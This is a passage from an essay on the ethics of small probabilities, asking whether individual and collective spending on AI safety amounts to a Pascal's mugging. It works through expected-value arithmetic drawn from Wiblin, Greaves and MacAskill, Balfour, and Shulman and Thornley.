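Wiblin said it would be completely reasonable to find the numbers far too optimistic. The last number is the hardest to defend. He checked it by noting that five people would have increased the total effort by about 20 percent, which means only about 25 people were doing such work. In a field a hundred times larger, five newcomers would add 0.2 percent. If their effect shrank in proportion, each would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of making the difference. Someone who now puts the chance of superintelligence at 50 percent instead of 10 percent would multiply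 that by five, to about 1 in 330,000.

Wiblin also listed four possibilities: the safety problem might rest on a misunderstanding, be fairly easy to solve, be a close call, or be almost impossible to solve. Extra work matters most if it is a close call, so a very high probability of catastrophe can mean that extra work is less likely to make a difference. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent because she thinks the problem is hopeless has less reason to work on it than someone who puts it at 20 percent and expects a close call.

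### A billion dollars and a $5,000 gift

The same kind of estimate is possible for money. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, but one of their estimates is useful even to people who disagree. They think that a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, as bad as human extinction or worse, over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The difference probability is then

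0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

With eight billion people alive, that is 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. This assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, but some of the catastrophes Greaves and MacAskill describe would leave people alive under the rule of an AI or a dictator. A catastrophe near the end of the century would also come too late to kill most people alive today. So $12,500 is probably too low for their conservative estimate of the risk. It is about three times their $4,000 figure for saving a life with mosquito nets.

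Now take a single donor who gives $5,000. If the effect is proportional, the gift has a difference probability of

(5,000 / 1,000,000,000) × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 20 billion. The cost per expected life hasn't changed, but the gift falls below cut-offs that the full billion clears.

| Action | Difference probability | Buffon's cut-off (10⁻⁴) | Borel's (10⁻⁶) | Tarsney's (10⁻⁹) | The one attributed to Monton (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) |
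|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's team of five | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| One member of the team | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| $1 billion of careful spending | 10⁻⁵ | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| One gift of $5,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Below | Below | Below | Above |

It takes 200,000 gifts of $5,000 to fund a billion-dollar programme. Someone who uses Borel's cut-off would take the programme seriously but ignore each gift that pays for it. With the lowest cut-off, they would ignore neither the programme nor the gifts, and with Buffon's they would ignore both.

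Greaves and MacAskill recognize the problem. They compare spending the $1 billion with wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride or a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, trips that each carry about a one-in-a-million risk of death. Nobody thinks these precautions are fanatical. For a gift of $10,000, which they say would lower the risk by about one in ten billion, they can't find a comparable everyday decision. The closest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they admit that we may wear it for other reasons.

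They conclude that the probabilities may be too small at the individual level but not at the societal level. They are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust our feelings about very low probabilities. That is convenient for their argument, and it needs some support from cases where people already accept tiny individual chances.

### Votes and wallets

Elections are the usual example. In a 2012 post, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin guessed that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. People may doubt that volunteering is worth the trouble, but he had never heard anyone dismiss it just for combining a low probability with a high payoff.

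Wiblin also objected to cut-offs in general. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 1 in 10 million chance of making a project succeed, and together they have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Under a cut-off of one in a million, no individual should take part, even though the group should go ahead. He found this too strange to accept.

He guessed that a talented person who spends a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe has a chance of success one or two orders of magnitude lower than the campaign volunteer's, which puts it between one in a million and one in a billion. The figure in his example three years later was between 60 and 60,000 times higher. He meant neither figure as a careful estimate, but the gap suggests how little anyone knows about this probability.

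We know much more about elections. In a close race with N voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is very roughly 1/N. A commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that as the electorate grows, the stakes grow about as fast as the chance shrinks. If voting is worthwhile in a country of ten million, it should also be worthwhile in a country of ten billion. He concluded that no probability is too small to act on if we understand where it comes from.

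Votes also add up, so voters together always decide an election even though one voter hardly ever does. One of Thornley's readers changed the coin story to reflect this. In the reader's version, an enormous number of people each have a wallet to give, and each wallet makes a small contribution to saving everyone. They would all be much better off paying, and it would be silly for each to refuse because their own share was so small.

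That is right about the new story, but it doesn't help the original stranger's case. He either can fix the coin or can't, so the chance of heaven would be no higher if a billion people gave him their wallets than if one person did.

So the collective reply works when the joint effort has a reasonable chance of success and each contribution adds to it. If the effort has probability P of succeeding and there are n equal contributors, each gets a share of P/n. We can make P/n as small as we like by dividing the work among more people, so we should use P to judge whether the work is worth doing. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer to the reader who asked about a $100 gift.

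Lewis gives an example from safety engineering. A sloppy building inspection rarely leads to a collapse, and a careful inspector may never prevent one in a whole career, but we still admire the careful inspector. Lewis hopes that work on existential risk will turn out to be equally undramatic, with many people each slightly reducing a risk that was already small.

The comparison with voting is limited, though, because voting takes an hour and a career takes decades. People may also vote for reasons other than swinging the result. One of Thornley's commenters argued that voters maintain a system in which ordinary people hold power, whoever wins. Another said that margins of victory influence policy. If people vote for these reasons, their voting doesn't show that they are willing to act on one-in-a-million chances.

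More importantly, we know the voters will choose a winner, but we don't know that AI safety researchers will find a solution or that the companies will use it. If the technical problem is impossible, a thousand more researchers won't help, just as a thousand more wallets wouldn't help the stranger. The collective reply answers a critic who says your contribution is too small, but not one who says everybody's contributions together will fail.

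### Making things worse

The stranger in the alley will either fix the coin or do nothing, but AI safety work could also increase the danger. A commenter who otherwise agreed with Thornley said that most people in the field seem to think some of its respected projects are doing harm, and only disagree about which ones. Thornley replied that you should count the probability of causing a catastrophe as well as the probability of averting one.

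Suppose a project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The project then lowers the overall risk by 1 in 100,000. If the two chances are swapped, it raises the risk by the same amount, and the size of the stakes becomes a reason to stop it.

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems fair for the field as a whole, since people trying to make AI safe should succeed more often than they make it dangerous. But the earlier arithmetic holds only if success is much more likely than backfiring. If the $1 billion also had a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the net reduction would fall to one in a million, and the cost per expected life would rise from $12,500 to $125,000.

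This is a serious objection to particular projects, but it isn't the Pascal's mugging charge. A project can have a large chance of making a difference and still be a bad idea because nobody knows whether it will help or do harm.

### The mugger in the pub

The philosopher Dylan Balfour shows in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* that a mugger can take his stakes from real research. In a pub, a stranger hands a descendant of Pascal some papers by Bostrom, Ord and Beckstead, which persuade him that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. The stranger then tells him that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If the descendant buys the stranger a pint, the brewery can finish the vaccine in time.

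Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story, supposing the plague is real, one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out early from some other cause. That cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. An average life has about 20,000 days, so the pint is still worth 2,000 days (the stranger says 200), and Pascal pays.

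The stranger then warns Pascal that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him for the rest of his life. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into an envoy about to sign a peace treaty. At another shop, the bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a dangerous temper. Pascal hopes these possibilities cancel out, but the stranger says they needn't cancel exactly. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability matters more than anything Pascal wants to buy.

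The papers in the story support only the estimate of the future's size. Pascal made up the figures of one in a billion and one in a million on the spot, so he could have escaped by refusing to act on numbers he had no grounds for.

He couldn't have escaped by saying that the pint does much less per pound than a gift to AI safety. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower-bound rate, a $2.50 gift has a difference probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, only 25 times Pascal's figure for the pint. The two cases differ in what happens when more people pay. If the brewery isn't making a vaccine, a million extra pints won't save anybody, so the probability for the whole scheme stays at 10⁻¹⁵. A billion dollars of AI safety work reaches 10⁻⁵ on the same estimate, if the work adds up as Greaves and MacAskill assume.

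### A future that may never arrive

Pascal's remark about early extinction also suggests a different objection. A reader of Brennan's essay wrote that when people compare AI safety to Pascal's wager, the tiny probability they have in mind is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, not the chance of extinction. A high risk of extinction soon makes that future even less likely, so he thought the comparison fits better as p(doom) rises.

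He is only partly right about this. Let p be the catastrophe probability this century, and let r be the chance that a vast future follows if we avoid the catastrophe. The probability of the vast future is

(1 − p) × r.

Raising p from 10 percent to 50 percent lowers the chance of the vast future from 0.9r to 0.5r, which is a small change by the standards of this debate. An action that reduces p by d raises that chance by d × r, whatever p was to begin with, so a high risk this century doesn't by itself make averting it less valuable.

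The probability r is tiny if later centuries are likely to be just as dangerous. At a steady 10 percent risk per century, humanity would last about ten centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 200 centuries would be below one in a billion. An argument that relies on a vast future therefore requires the risk to fall a long way and stay low, and Thorstad thinks nobody has adequately supported that claim.

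Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this worry. Their main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴, and very unlikely possibilities dominate figures like that. A 0.01 percent chance of filling the Milky Way, for example, would contribute 10³² people on its own. So they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁴ people, which leaves out digital minds and any settlement of space. Spending on AI then still saves 100 lives per $100, against 0.025 for mosquito nets, but their examples of asteroid detection and pandemic prevention no longer beat the nets. Even the figure of 10¹⁴ assumes that humanity survives for about a million years, and someone who expects the next century to be dangerous too won't accept that assumption either.

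Some other work doesn't settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a benevolent planner should accept an immediate, one-off extinction risk from AI only if it is below 0.28 percent. But the model's planner has an infinite time horizon, so a critic who objects to counting the far future can reject the result. Kosonen makes the stronger claim, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that people should still be longtermists even if they treat small probabilities as zero.

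People can care about AI risk without agreeing with her. Brennan's reader thought that a 10 percent chance of extinction deserves a lot of concern, whatever one thinks about the distant future. He was objecting to the claim that any reduction in that risk, however tiny, outweighs everything else. That objection applies to Bostrom's passage about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, but not to an estimate that counts only living people.

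### What $400 billion might buy

Thornley had already helped to make such an estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, written with Shulman. They take the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution and apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, which include 10 percent for AI, they get a combined risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

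Their proposed programme includes vaccine prototypes, a network that would check wastewater for new pathogens, measures to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. From there the calculation is simple:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
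- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more in such calculations, judging by what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

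About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the programme costs.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make their own case harder. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better guess than 0.1, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also used the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. They also don't count the benefits of saving foreigners or preventing smaller disasters.

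The weakest input is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to picture an enormous number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but is hardly evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the programme pays off for living Americans only if it prevents a catastrophe in at least about 1 in 1,300 of those worlds, so there isn't much room for error. A critic who thinks governments would waste the money has a real argument.

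The total also says little about AI, because AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the money. We can use the same method to ask what that $10 billion would have to achieve. To be worth it for Americans alive today, it would need to lower the decade's risk by

(10 / 517) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0019 percentage points, or about 1 in 52,000.

If every billion did as much as the first, Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound would give a reduction of 1 in 10,000 over the century. The spending would pass if about a fifth of that reduction came in the first ten years. All these figures are the judgments of people who want more work on the problem, so they could easily be too generous. But a critic who disputes them has to argue about how effective the work would be, and the chances in dispute are far above one in a million.

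### Who is being asked to act

In a discussion of his coin story, Thornley agreed with a reader that much depends on who is making the decision. The reader said that people who reply that "p(doom) is high" are usually talking about what society should do. That reply relies on the unstated premise that if the risk is high, the decision-maker has a high chance of averting it. Thornley thought this premise was safe enough to leave unstated for the US government or the world, but far too doubtful for an individual.

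That seems right. A government can pass laws and negotiate treaties as well as spend money. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and a policy would remove a hundredth of it, the probability that the policy makes the difference is 1 in 1,000, which is above even Buffon's cut-off. A critic who grants the 10 percent could still say that the policy would fail, cost too much or restrict people's freedom, but would be wrong to call the argument for it a Pascal's mugging.

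But governments tend to act only when somebody presses them to. Shulman and Thornley describe this as a collective action problem, because a safer world benefits nearly everyone while the few who work for it bear most of the burden. Those few must be willing to act even though their chance of making a difference is much smaller than the government's.

For someone choosing a career, the sensible comparison is with what else she could do. Suppose that in another job she would save 100 lives for certain. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, AI safety work has the higher expected value if her difference probability is above

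100 / (8 × 10⁹), or 1 in 80 million.

She would easily clear that threshold at Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 and fail at one in a billion, the bottom of his earlier range. At one in 10 million, expected value favors AI safety, but Borel would tell her to take the other job. So she has to decide what she thinks about small probabilities, unless she has good reason to believe her own chance is fairly high. She can learn something about her chance from her skills and from what similar researchers have achieved.

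A donor with $5,000 has a harder choice. At $4,000 per life, mosquito nets would save 1.25 people on average. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the same gift to AI safety saves 0.4 lives in expectation, so a donor who counts only people alive today should buy the nets. The two gifts save the same expected number of lives at a risk of about 0.31 percent, a little below the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. At 1 percent, the AI gift saves four lives in expectation, but only through a one in 2 billion chance of saving everybody. A donor who still prefers the nets may accept every estimate of the danger and object only to such a small chance of making a difference. She could also see her gift as part of a joint effort, as a voter might see a vote, and give it to AI safety.

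She would still need to know that the effort is real. A commenter on *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* warned that a charity's claim to be the best use of her money may be no evidence, since frauds and self-deceived people would say the same. He suggested asking for solid achievements in mathematics or computer science. Capable researchers will probably have some already, while a fraud would find it easier to look for a more gullible donor.
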